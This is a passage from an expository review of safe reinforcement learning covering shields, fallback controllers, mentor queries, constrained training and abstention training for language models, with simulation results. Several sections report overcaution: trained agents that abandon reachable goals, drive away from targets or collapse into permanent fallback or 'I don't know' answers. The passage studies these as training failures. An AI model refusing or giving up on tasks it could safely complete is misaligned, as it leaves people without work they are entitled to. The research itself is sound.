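Engineers used this scheme before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. In the *Simplex architecture*, a simple, verified controller backs up a complex one that engineers cannot verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. A computer can run the fast program first, check whether its output is sorted, and switch to the slow one if the output is wrong or late. A command to a machine is harder to check, because nobody may know which command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to know that the simple controller can still stabilise the state the command leads to.

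Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable. The complex component can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, and lists a human pilot among the possible primary controllers. The fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

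In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain it after each unsafe proposal. Returning control matters for a learned agent, which may make many poor proposals early in training and would otherwise get no further practice.

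In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. They compute the shield before training by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent wins if it can avoid a violation forever, whichever permitted moves the environment makes. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still win after taking it.

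One of their examples is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while a valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. After any change, the valve has to stay in its new position for three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can be reopened.

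A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. With replacement, designers have to decide what the agent should learn from the blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two rules, one that penalizes the blocked action and one that gives it the reward the replacement earned. Under the second rule the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. An agent that behaves safely under a shield may not have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

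A much simpler check tests only whether the proposed action satisfies the constraints now. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) uses this check and replaces any action that fails with one from a hand-written set of rules. In a simulated site with a heat pump, boiler and batteries, the agent with this fallback started at 94.6% of the performance that an unshielded agent reached after training, while the unshielded agent started at 35.5%. This check is enough only where an acceptable action will still be available at the next step. It would not protect the car, which can hold its speed for another half second at 30 metres without hitting anything but may then be unable to stop in time. The paper's second method has no separate fallback. It makes the agent choose again until an action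 passes, so the loop never ends if no action can pass.

### When the model is wrong

Bastani assumes that the program can predict exactly how the robot will move and that its sensors detect obstacles correctly. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 3 metres per second each second. Its true braking distance from 20 metres per second is then about 67 metres, but the check still uses 40 metres. The car starts braking 47 metres from the wall, as in the table, and hits it at about 11 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes stronger braking.

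A designer can allow for wet roads by assuming the weaker braking everywhere, but the car must then brake from about 67 metres on dry roads too. People can be harder to allow for than weather. If someone might step out 5 metres ahead at any moment, the car can never exceed 5 metres per second, because it would travel 2.5 metres before its next decision and another 2.5 while braking. If someone might step out directly in front of it, the car can be proved safe only if it never moves, which is the freezing robot problem again.

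The safety guarantee for the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues also depends on the designer's simplified model of the environment. Their proof rules out violations only until the environment makes a move that the model excludes. In the game, such a move counts as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model.

One response is to learn the model from data and track its uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lets the learned policy act only if the fallback could return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps with high enough probability. The guarantee comes from adding up the chance of failure permitted at each step. To limit the total to at most 1% over 1,000 equally risky steps, each step can have at most a 0.001% chance of failure. At 0.1%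 per step, the total reaches 100%, so the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

The fallback has to exist from the beginning. Bastani requires every run to start in a state that the fallback can keep safe. *RECREG* (2026) trains its fallback alongside the task policy and likewise assumes that all starting states are safe under it. This assumption is stronger for a fallback that is still learning than for one that engineers have already verified.

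### A fallback that reaches the goal

These methods prove that an agent stays safe, but not that it finishes its task. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (November 2026), Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko focus instead on proving that the agent reaches its goal. Their wrapper combines a trained policy, which earns more reward but sometimes fails to reach the goal, with a fallback controller that reaches it reliably but inefficiently.

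The wrapper bases its choice on the trained policy's *critic*, a network that estimates future reward from the current state. If the estimate exceeds the last recorded estimate by at least a set amount, the trained policy acts and the wrapper records the new estimate. If it doesn't, the trained policy may still act, with a probability that shrinks over time. Otherwise the fallback acts. By default, the fallback also takes over whenever the system is inside the goal region.

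The main theorem assumes that the critic's estimates have a finite upper bound and that, from every starting state, the fallback converges to the goal region with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The wrapped policy then converges to it with at least the same probability, because the trained policy gets only finitely many turns. If the estimates start at −10, cannot exceed 0 and must rise by 0.05 each time, they can set at most 200 records, which gives the trained policy at most 200 turns. The trained policy can also act by chance, but the probabilities of this have a finite sum, so those turns eventually run out too. From then on the fallback acts alone, and by assumption it can reach the goal from wherever the trained policy has left the system.

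Designers can satisfy the first assumption by capping the critic's output. The second is much harder to satisfy because the wrapper needs a controller that already solves the task from every state, which it then improves on.

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, each with a poorly trained, a moderately trained and a well-trained policy. They ran 100 trials of every combination. Their recommended setting, called Guarded, reached the goal in every trial. The fallback supplied between 55.5% and 90.4% of the actions, depending on the task and the policy. The table gives the results for swinging a pendulum upright with the well-trained policy.

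| Controller | Trials that reached the goal | Actions from the fallback | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 77% | 0% | −341 |
| Fallback alone | 100% | 100% | −373 |
| Guarded wrapper | 100% | 84.7% | −203 |

The combination did better than either part, even though the trained policy chose fewer than one action in six. With the poorly trained policy and the most permissive setting, the agent reached the goal in only 2% of trials, and the fallback supplied 6.7% of actions. The theorem also covers that setting, but it guarantees only that the agent eventually reaches the goal, and each trial ended after 200 steps.

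The theorem also does not guarantee safety on the way to the goal. Malaniya and colleagues state that their wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations. In one of their tasks, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone, where rewards are low. With the poorly trained policy, the Guarded wrapper always reached the opening, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. The car is a plainer example of how reaching a goal can be guaranteed without guaranteeing safety. If its goal were only to come to rest, always braking would achieve it from any state, including the one 30 metres from the wall.

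### Asking a mentor

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have neither an accurate model nor a proven fallback. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, without any way to tell in advance which is which. If the agent tries one to find out, it may be stuck with the low reward and unable to use what it learned, so it needs information from someone who already knows which action is better.

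In their model, the agent acts for T steps in an environment that never resets and where some errors are irreparable. At each step it may ask a *mentor*, who immediately says what they would do in that situation. The agent gets no other feedback, not even its reward. It has to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor would have from the same starting point, while asking less and less often.

To ask the mentor less often, the agent has to reuse old answers, which is safe only if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalisation*. If the agent in state s copies what the mentor did in another state s′, instead of doing what the mentor would do in s, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step must change by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a constant. Their example is two spots on X-rays that measure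 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If L were 0.2 per millimetre, treating the larger spot like the smaller one could change the probability by at most 0.02.

Like a shield, the agent checks a proposed action before taking it, but it uses the mentor's past choices instead of a simulation. A predictor trained on the mentor's answers proposes the action. The agent then searches the unfamiliar states in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If one of them is close enough to the present state, the agent takes the action; otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, which keeps improving the predictor.

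The permitted distance depends on how long the agent will run. When a single number describes the state, the distance is 1/√T for a run of T steps, so it falls from 0.1 for 100 steps to 0.001 for a million. Because the limit tightens in this way, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor, summed over the whole run, shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The price is more questions. If n numbers describe the state, the bounds on the number of questions and on *regret*, the reward the agent loses relative to the mentor, both grow roughly as

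T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks both tend to zero. Leaving aside the other factors in the bound, a run of a million steps with n = 1 allows about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps. With n = 10 it allows about 534,000, or 53%, and the fraction would fall to 1% only at 10⁴⁴ steps. If the input were a camera image, n would be in the thousands. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. The bounds also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known and fairly simple class.

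### Caution from pessimism

An agent can also decide when to ask by considering what might go wrong. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent (2020) keeps several models of how the world might work and judges its plans by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. If that result is bad, the agent defers to a mentor.

Suppose a robot is about to go through an unfamiliar doorway. Its three models have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and predict rewards of 10, 8 and −50. The average is 6.3, so an agent that maximises expected reward goes through. A pessimistic agent that considers all three models plans for the worst case, −50, and defers. Once experience rules out the third model, the worst case is 8 and the pessimistic agent can proceed alone. Its caution comes from its uncertainty, so it doesn't need a separate rule about doorways.

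The designer still has to decide which models are plausible enough to count. If the robot considers only its most probable models, up to a combined probability of 90%, it ignores the third model and goes through. If it considers every model it can represent, some model will probably predict disaster for almost any action, and the robot will keep deferring. If no model includes the real danger, such as a glass door, even the worst case looks safe.

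The two approaches can differ in when the agent asks the mentor for help. The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks in any situation far from its precedents, even if every plausible model predicts no harm, whereas a pessimistic agent would go ahead. In a familiar situation, the pessimistic agent may still defer because one model predicts a bad result, while the agent of Plaut and colleagues would reuse the mentor's earlier answer.

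The guarantees also measure success differently. Plaut and colleagues classify Cohen and Hutter's work among results that focus on safety or judge reward relative to the agent's earlier errors. Under the second standard, an agent that has made an irreparable mistake does well if it earns as much reward as is still possible. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path, so a mistake at the first step counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

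### What asking requires

Plaut and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how far its present state is from the nearest precedent, though it doesn't have to know L. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. A measure that exaggerates differences only makes the agent ask for help too often, but one that misses an important difference is dangerous, because the agent then confidently applies an old answer to a new problem. In the X-ray example, a measure based only on size would fail if the risk jumped abruptly at 3 millimetres.

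The mentor also has to be competent, because the theorem measures the agent's regret against the mentor's performance. An agent that faithfully copies a reckless mentor has no regret. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) had shown that an agent can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result covers only environments with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses about how they work.

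Finally, the mentor has to answer before the agent acts. In the model the answer is instant, but a remote supervisor may need ten seconds to look at the camera and reply. A car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres in that time. If it keeps its speed while it waits, it must ask at least 240 metres from the wall to leave room to brake. If it starts braking when it asks, it needs only 40 metres and is safe even if no answer ever comes.

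## Training experiments in simulation: crossing the line, giving up, or choosing between them

A program that checks every action can keep a badly trained agent safe, but only training can teach the agent to finish its task and to judge when finishing is too risky. In simulation, training often fails to find the best policy for its own objective. Some agents keep breaking the constraint, while others abandon goals they could have reached safely.

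### Eleven methods with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, with ten others on the hardest navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium and on two tasks with a speed limit. They gave the other ten a cost limit of zero, which SB-TRPO aims for by design, and trained every algorithm from five random starting points for 20 million steps each. In the Point Goal task, a small robot must drive to a target without touching hazards or vases. The table shows seven of the eleven algorithms. The reward is an average over all runs that counts any run with a violation as zero.

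| Algorithm | Runs without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |
| CUP | 15% | 0.95 |

At each step, the robot earns a little reward for moving closer to the target and loses a little for moving away, so the negative totals for CPO and C-TRPO mean that the robot, on balance, drove away from the target. A robot that never moved would earn about zero and presumably touch nothing, since the hazards don't move either. CPO and C-TRPO did worse than that on both reward and safety. The limit of zero therefore seems to have been achievable, although none of the eleven algorithms met it.

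Videos of other tasks show similar behaviour. With a car-like robot, CPO and C-TRPO learned to stay out of the area that contained the target and the hazards. When the task was to drive in circles, they moved back and forth near the centre, and a swimming robot sometimes swam backwards. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian went after the target and drove recklessly through hazards. SB-TRPO steered slowly around obstacles but violated the constraint in about a third of Point Goal runs. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards before deploying such a policy.

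Agents gave up in this way in other comparisons too. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), competing methods often kept costs low by failing the task and staying in safe but unproductive places. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports a task on which one method, VICRL, reduced cost by 88% compared with an unconstrained agent, while the paper's own method, SafeQIL, reduced it by 76%. VICRL looks better on cost alone, but it gave up on the task more completely, with a reward of −14.12 compared with SafeQIL's −3.81.

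### How a cost-only step teaches avoidance

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) changes the policy in small steps. If any such step would bring the policy within its cost limit, CPO takes the one that does so with the highest reward. Otherwise, it takes a *recovery step*, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward. With a limit of zero, a policy that still makes occasional mistakes can spend most of its training in recovery.

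Wagner and colleagues use a two-state example to show how this can go wrong. From the first state, the agent can enter the second, where one action is safe and earns a reward of 1, and the other causes a violation. The best policy always enters the second state and takes the safe action.

Suppose the untrained agent enters on 30% of runs and, once inside, takes the unsafe action half the time. Its expected cost is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The agent could lower this by learning the safe action or by entering less often. Entering more often raises the cost as long as the agent has any chance of taking the unsafe action, and the limit on the size of each change keeps that chance above zero. Recovery steps therefore never make the agent enter more often. Even if it becomes almost perfectly safe inside the room, it will enter on at most 30% of runs and earn at most 0.3 out of a possible 1.

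The example proves only that recovery steps can cause lasting avoidance. To see whether they did so in the simulated tasks, Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each change to the policy and the direction that would have raised reward fastest. For CPO and C-TRPO, which also has a recovery step, the angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the changes had little effect on reward or lowered it. For SB-TRPO, the angle was mostly between 60 and 70 degrees in the circle task.

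SB-TRPO requires each change to the policy to achieve only a set fraction of the largest available cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments, which leaves room to raise reward. In the example, this lets the agent practise the safe action instead of just avoiding the room. In theory, any fraction below 100% eventually leads to the same cost and reward. But in the experiments, raising the fraction from 60% to 90% traded reward for safety along a nearly straight line. The trained policies were therefore still some way from the theorem's optimum, and the designer had to choose how much reward to give up for safety.

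A newer method, presented in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026), explicitly compares the direction that would raise reward with the direction that would lower the predicted risk of a future violation. If the two conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines what is left. In the doorway example, the reward direction is to enter more often and act more safely, while the risk direction is to enter less often and act more safely. At the starting probabilities, the parts about entering cancel, so the combined change only makes the agent act more safely. By the time the agent takes the safe action 80% of the time, the same calculation also makes it enter more often.

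Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, each of these combined changes both raises reward and lowers risk. The method still uses a version of the recovery step, following the risk direction alone when the two directions are almost exactly opposed. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, it stayed within the constraints from every tested state and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average. Other constrained methods fell further short of that result or broke the constraints. This comparison is possible because braking is simple enough to have a known optimum, which most navigation tasks lack.

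### Penalties that only rise

TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian have no recovery step. They adjust the penalty for violations, the Lagrange multiplier, during training. When the limit is zero, no policy can go below it, so the penalty can only rise. An agent that caused many violations before it became skilled still faces the resulting penalty afterward.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that these methods depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. The agent stays unsafe if that value is too small and over-conservative if it is too large. But the starting value doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Both Lagrangian algorithms in the table started at 0.001 and adjusted the multiplier at the same rate, yet one avoided violations in 79% of runs and earned almost nothing, while the other avoided them in 47% and earned 1.3.

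An obvious remedy is to allow some violations, so that the penalty can fall and CPO can leave its recovery phase. Wagner and colleagues tried a limit of 15 with four algorithms. The table gives the average reward and the share of runs without a violation for two of them.

| Task | Algorithm | Limit of 0 | Limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | CPO | −1.3, 86% | 0.29, 69% |
| Point Goal | C-TRPO | −2.2, 88% | 1.2, 66% |
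| Driving in circles | CPO | 0.96, 99% | 8.3, 54% |
| Driving in circles | C-TRPO | 0.54, 97% | 11, 69% |
| Swimming with a speed limit | CPO | −3.8, 99% | 0.001, 0.1% |
| Swimming with a speed limit | C-TRPO | −18, 97% | 0.05, 0.9% |

They argue that the higher limit sacrificed a lot of safety for little extra reward. That is true for the swimmer, which broke the speed limit in almost every run, but hard to reconcile with the circle task, where rewards rose from below 1 to 8.3 and 11. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with the higher limit came close to SB-TRPO, which had a reward of 1.6 and no violations in 68% of runs.

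A looser limit can therefore stop an agent from giving up, but how loose it must be depends on the task. Wagner and colleagues estimate that agents needed a limit of about 17 to learn the hardest navigation tasks, while a limit well below 1 was enough for the speed and circle tasks.

An agent can also become too cautious because training rewards safety too much. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond without falling in. If training keeps rewarding the robot for lowering its expected cost further below the limit, it may get the most reward by staying well away from the water and never reaching the rock.

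Their method makes this bonus level off as the margin grows. A policy whose expected cost is m below the limit receives a bonus of α(1 − exp(−m/α)), where α is the maximum bonus. With α = 0.5, a margin of 0.5 earns 0.32 and a margin of 5 earns just under 0.5, so the agent has little reason to seek the larger margin. On two simulated running robots with a cost limit of 25, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations. Raising α to 0.5 brought costs under control at a reasonable reward, and further increases made little difference to safety.

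### Adding the constraint after training

Since constraints can interfere with learning, a designer might prefer to train the agent without them and add them after it has learned its task. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, tested this on a simulated warehouse robot that collects an item, carries it to a destination and puts it down while avoiding a moving forklift. A *behaviour tree*, a hand-built set of rules, switches between separately trained policies for moving, grasping and placing.

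The constraints forbid the robot from coming too close to the forklift or undoing a step it has already completed, for example by dropping the item. A trained network estimates which actions would lead to a violation, now or later, and the robot can't select those actions. Rietz and colleagues evaluated each version on 1,000 random runs.

| How the policies trained | Constraints active in the test | Success | Timeout | Other failure | Runs in which the robot lost the item |
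|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without constraints | No | 78% | 3% | 19% | 54.6% |
| Without constraints | Yes | 44% | 31% | 25% | 0.2% |
| With penalties for violations | No | 83% | 1% | 16% | 13.8% |
| With penalties for violations | Yes | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Under the constraints | Yes | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

Adding the constraints afterwards stopped the robot from losing items, but it also made timeouts ten times as common and nearly halved the success rate. Rietz and colleagues give the example of a placing policy that learns to finish by dropping the item from an unsafe height. Once the constraint blocks the drop, the policy has no other way to finish, so the robot runs out of time. The robot hasn't learned to fall back, though its behavior might look like caution. The policies trained with penalties had mostly stopped dropping items already, which is probably why the added constraints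 changed so little for them.

The constraints were less effective around the forklift. The robot still came too close in 34% of runs when the constraints were new to it, and in 19% when it had trained under them. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not provide enough data for the network to learn which actions are dangerous.

A simpler test shows another way an agent can fail to make progress. A moving point had to reach a goal on the far side of an unsafe area. One policy was for reaching the goal and another was for leaving the area. Without the constraints, the first policy drove the point into the area, the second drove it out, and the tree then returned control to the first, which drove it in again. Returning control after a fallback helps only if the task policy then does something different.

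### When a reward for falling back takes over

None of these agents were rewarded for choosing to fall back. Arora and colleagues offered such a reward and found that ordinary training still went wrong. In their SafeMaze task, a small network guides an agent through a 15-by-15 maze. Reaching the goal within 50 steps earns 1, reaching a nearby safe square earns c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earns nothing. Every maze has a clear passage to the safe square and a route to the goal, which is harder to reach.

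They first used two common versions of *policy gradient*, a method that runs the policy many times and makes the choices from better-than-average runs more likely. With c = 0.4, both versions produced an agent that went to the safe square every time within a few updates. They then varied c for one version. At 0.1, the agent stopped using the safe square and kept attempting mazes, with a high error rate. At 0.2, it solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, it always went to the safe square.

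The agent solved roughly 20% of mazes at the start. By the threshold rule, an agent with that success rate should prefer a fallback worth 0.4, so the early updates suited its skill at the time. With more practice, it might have earned more than 0.4 by attempting the maze. But an agent that always falls back gets no practice, so it never learns whether it could do better than the fallback.

Training also barely changes an agent that almost always falls back. Suppose the network assigns a score to each of the three outcomes and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the ordinary objective, the gradient for the success score is the probability of success multiplied by the difference between 1 and the average reward. If the agent falls back 98% of the time and succeeds and fails 1% of the time each, with a fallback reward of c = 0.4, the gradient is about 0.006. If success and failure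 drop to 0.1% each, it is about 0.0006. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient generally shrinks like this when any of the three outcomes becomes much more likely than the others.

The replacement, GracefulRL, uses the logarithmic objective introduced earlier. Its success term, (1 − c) log P(success), falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so an agent that always falls back now scores very poorly. The error term also falls without limit as errors approach certainty. In the numerical example, the push towards success is about 0.59 when the chance of success is 1% and 0.60 when it is 0.1%. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 1% is worth as much as raising it from 1% to 10%, because the success term is logarithmic.

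In practice, the algorithm estimates this from a batch of runs and gives rare successes extra weight. Suppose a batch of 64 runs contains one success, 60 fallbacks and three errors, again with c = 0.4. The success counts 2.5 times as much as each fallback under the ordinary reward, and more than 90 times as much under GracefulRL before any smoothing.

The batch still has to include a success. If the agent succeeds in 1% of runs, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of including one, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. The proof that the push survives applies to exact averages, not to estimates from small batches. With c = 0.8, GracefulRL itself collapsed to permanent fallback when Arora and colleagues used 16 or 32 runs per update, but it kept solving some mazes when they used 64.

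Simpler remedies didn't work as well. Rewarding the agent for varying its actions never prevented collapse, and at the strongest setting one algorithm failed every maze instead of always falling back. Keeping the fallback reward below the agent's current success rate did better in the maze, but GracefulRL solved more mazes with fewer errors. When Arora and colleagues used the second method to train language models on mathematics, the fallback eventually disappeared. The larger model fell back in about 30% of attempts at one stage, but in fewer than 0.1% by the end, when about 57% of its attempts were wrong.

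### Mathematics problems

For the mathematics experiments, Arora and colleagues trained two small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to either solve a problem or answer "I don't know". They trained each model with five values of c at once and added a sentence to every problem that matched its value of c. For c = 0.8, the sentence was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model gave a wrong answer 79.1% of the time with the sentence for c = 0 and 8.9% of the time with the sentence for c = 0.8. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

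Even in the cautious setting, c = 0.8, at least a third of the answers the model gave were wrong, since it can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems at c = 0 and therefore solved at most 17.8% at c = 0.8. These errors fit the occasional guessing that GracefulRL's objective makes optimal.

The ordinary method failed here too. With c = 0.4, it trained the smaller model to answer "I don't know" to every training problem, whereas with GracefulRL the model solved 21% and abstained on 58%. Arora and colleagues also tried training models to state their confidence, then discarding answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold, but GracefulRL solved more problems at a given error rate.

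The models often wrote out a reason before abstaining. In a problem about marbles, the larger model derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3, wrote that this was impossible, failed to find the mistake and gave up. In other problems, it wrote that it lacked time or couldn't recall the right theorem. These explanations are easier for a user to act on than a confident guess, but they don't establish why the model abstained.

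### Minesweeper and the last few turns

Minesweeper requires a new decision after every move, whereas a maths problem needs only one decision about whether to answer. Arora and colleagues used six-by-six boards with six mines, and a language model with 4 billion parameters chose one cell each turn. Uncovering a mine counted as an error, clearing every safe cell as a success, and surviving until the turns ran out as a fallback. The model could always play safe by choosing a cell that was already visible, which used up a turn and changed nothing. Arora and colleagues trained the model on boards with eight turns and tested it on 500 new boards with 12 turns.

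| Training method | Fallback reward c | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback reward | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

At c = 0.5, the model solved more boards and hit fewer mines. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe kept it in positions from which it could still finish. The ten-point gain is too large to be explained by the choice of 500 boards. However, they appear to have trained only one model at each setting, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gain. The slight drop at c = 0.25 is another reason for caution.

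Without a fallback reward, the model hit far more mines in the second half of the game. Suppose one turn remains, and uncovering a cell has a 10% chance of finishing the board and a 30% chance of hitting a mine. If only finishing the board is rewarded, uncovering the cell earns 0.1 on average and playing safe earns nothing, so the model should uncover it. With a fallback reward of 0.5 for neither finishing nor hitting a mine, uncovering the cell earns 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average and playing safe earns 0.5. The model trained with that reward made few errors even on the last turn.

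### Questions with no answer

Arora and colleagues also tested the larger mathematics model on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as those with a false premise or a missing fact. The subjects include history, medicine and moral dilemmas, none of which were part of the training. The F1 score combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It rose from 0.472 with the sentence for c = 0.2 to 0.677 with the one for c = 0.8. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.590.

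The instruction to be careful clearly affected behaviour outside mathematics, but it is less clear whether the model could tell which questions were unanswerable. About 45% of the questions had no answer, so a model that abstained on every one would score about 0.62 on the whole collection. The comparison is approximate because the published scores average over the datasets, but 0.677 isn't far above the score for always abstaining. Arora and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction, because they trained the model to abstain on answerable questions that are too hard for it, and the benchmark counts this as a mistake.

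### What small simulated worlds leave out

In SafeMaze, one agent never used the safe square and another always did, and the only difference between them was the fallback reward. This case shows that a sensible ordering of success, fallback and error does not guarantee sensible behaviour. It doesn't show how often a larger agent on a realistic task would collapse in the same way.

SafeMaze and Minesweeper also left out unsolvable tasks. Every maze had a route to the goal, and every Minesweeper board could be solved without guessing. An agent that gave up on a maze or board either lacked skill or was too cautious, so neither game could test for restraint.

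Falling back was also unusually easy, because the safe square was always accessible and choosing a visible cell in Minesweeper carried no risk. A robot holding a heavy object has no similarly safe option. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify and may differ greatly between domains. They have not tested their method on coding agents or other long tasks, or on training that reuses data from older versions of the policy.

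Finally, the simulator always identified the outcome correctly. If a scorer in a dead-end task wrongly marked one violation in a batch of 64 runs as a success, that violation would receive the extra weight meant for rare successes. This weighting, which gets an agent out of permanent fallback, could then train it to break the rule.

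## Does trained caution carry over to new conditions?

Except for the mathematics model on AbstentionBench, the simulated agents mostly faced tests that resembled their training. Caution learned in one set of conditions may not work in others.

Trained caution can fail in new conditions in three ways. The agent may *miss the danger* because it doesn't recognise that the constraint applies. If the delivery robot learned to give way to people standing in dry corridors, it may run into someone lying on the floor because it only learned to recognise upright people. The agent may also recognise the danger but have *no working fallback*. On a wet floor, the robot may see a person and brake, then slide into them. Or the agent may *fall back needlessly*, which is over-conservatism. In a clothes shop, the robot may wait indefinitely for a mannequin to move.

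The most likely failure depends partly on what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in where an agent starts, how the environment responds, the reward, and what the agent observes. In its examples, an agent must reach a target on a grid while avoiding obstacles. If the agent's view shifts by one cell, it may miss an obstacle directly ahead. If obstacles that used to stay still begin to move, the agent may still see them but step aside too late.

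### One patient in training, nine in the test

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated people with diabetes to study a change in how the environment responds, in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Insulin lowers blood glucose faster and further in some patients than in others, and the agent can't observe these differences directly. Every five minutes it receives 14 numbers, including the latest glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal, and recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate. Glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The cost function penalises readings below that range more heavily than readings above it because low glucose is the more urgent danger.

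Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms on three kinds of patient: type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. They trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults within each kind. Each policy learned from a single patient and then treated nine others without further training. The table gives the share of time that glucose was in the safe range and a risk index, which rises as glucose approaches dangerously high or low levels.

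| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
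| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient in the safe range more than 80% of the time with a risk index below 5, but none of them met either threshold with new patients. The eighth, PCPO, never learned to treat even the training patient. Under CPO, a new patient spent about five and a half hours a day outside the safe range, compared with three hours for the training patient. Both tests lasted seven simulated days, so test length doesn't explain the gap.

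The agents could read the new patients' glucose, so they had information about the constraint itself, but they seem to have misjudged what the next dose would do. For all seven agents, low-glucose events were more common than high-glucose events in every kind of patient, as one would expect if doses that suited the training patient were too strong for many others. This was mainly a failure to recognize danger, and the cost limit couldn't prevent it because during training it applied only to the cost of treating one person.

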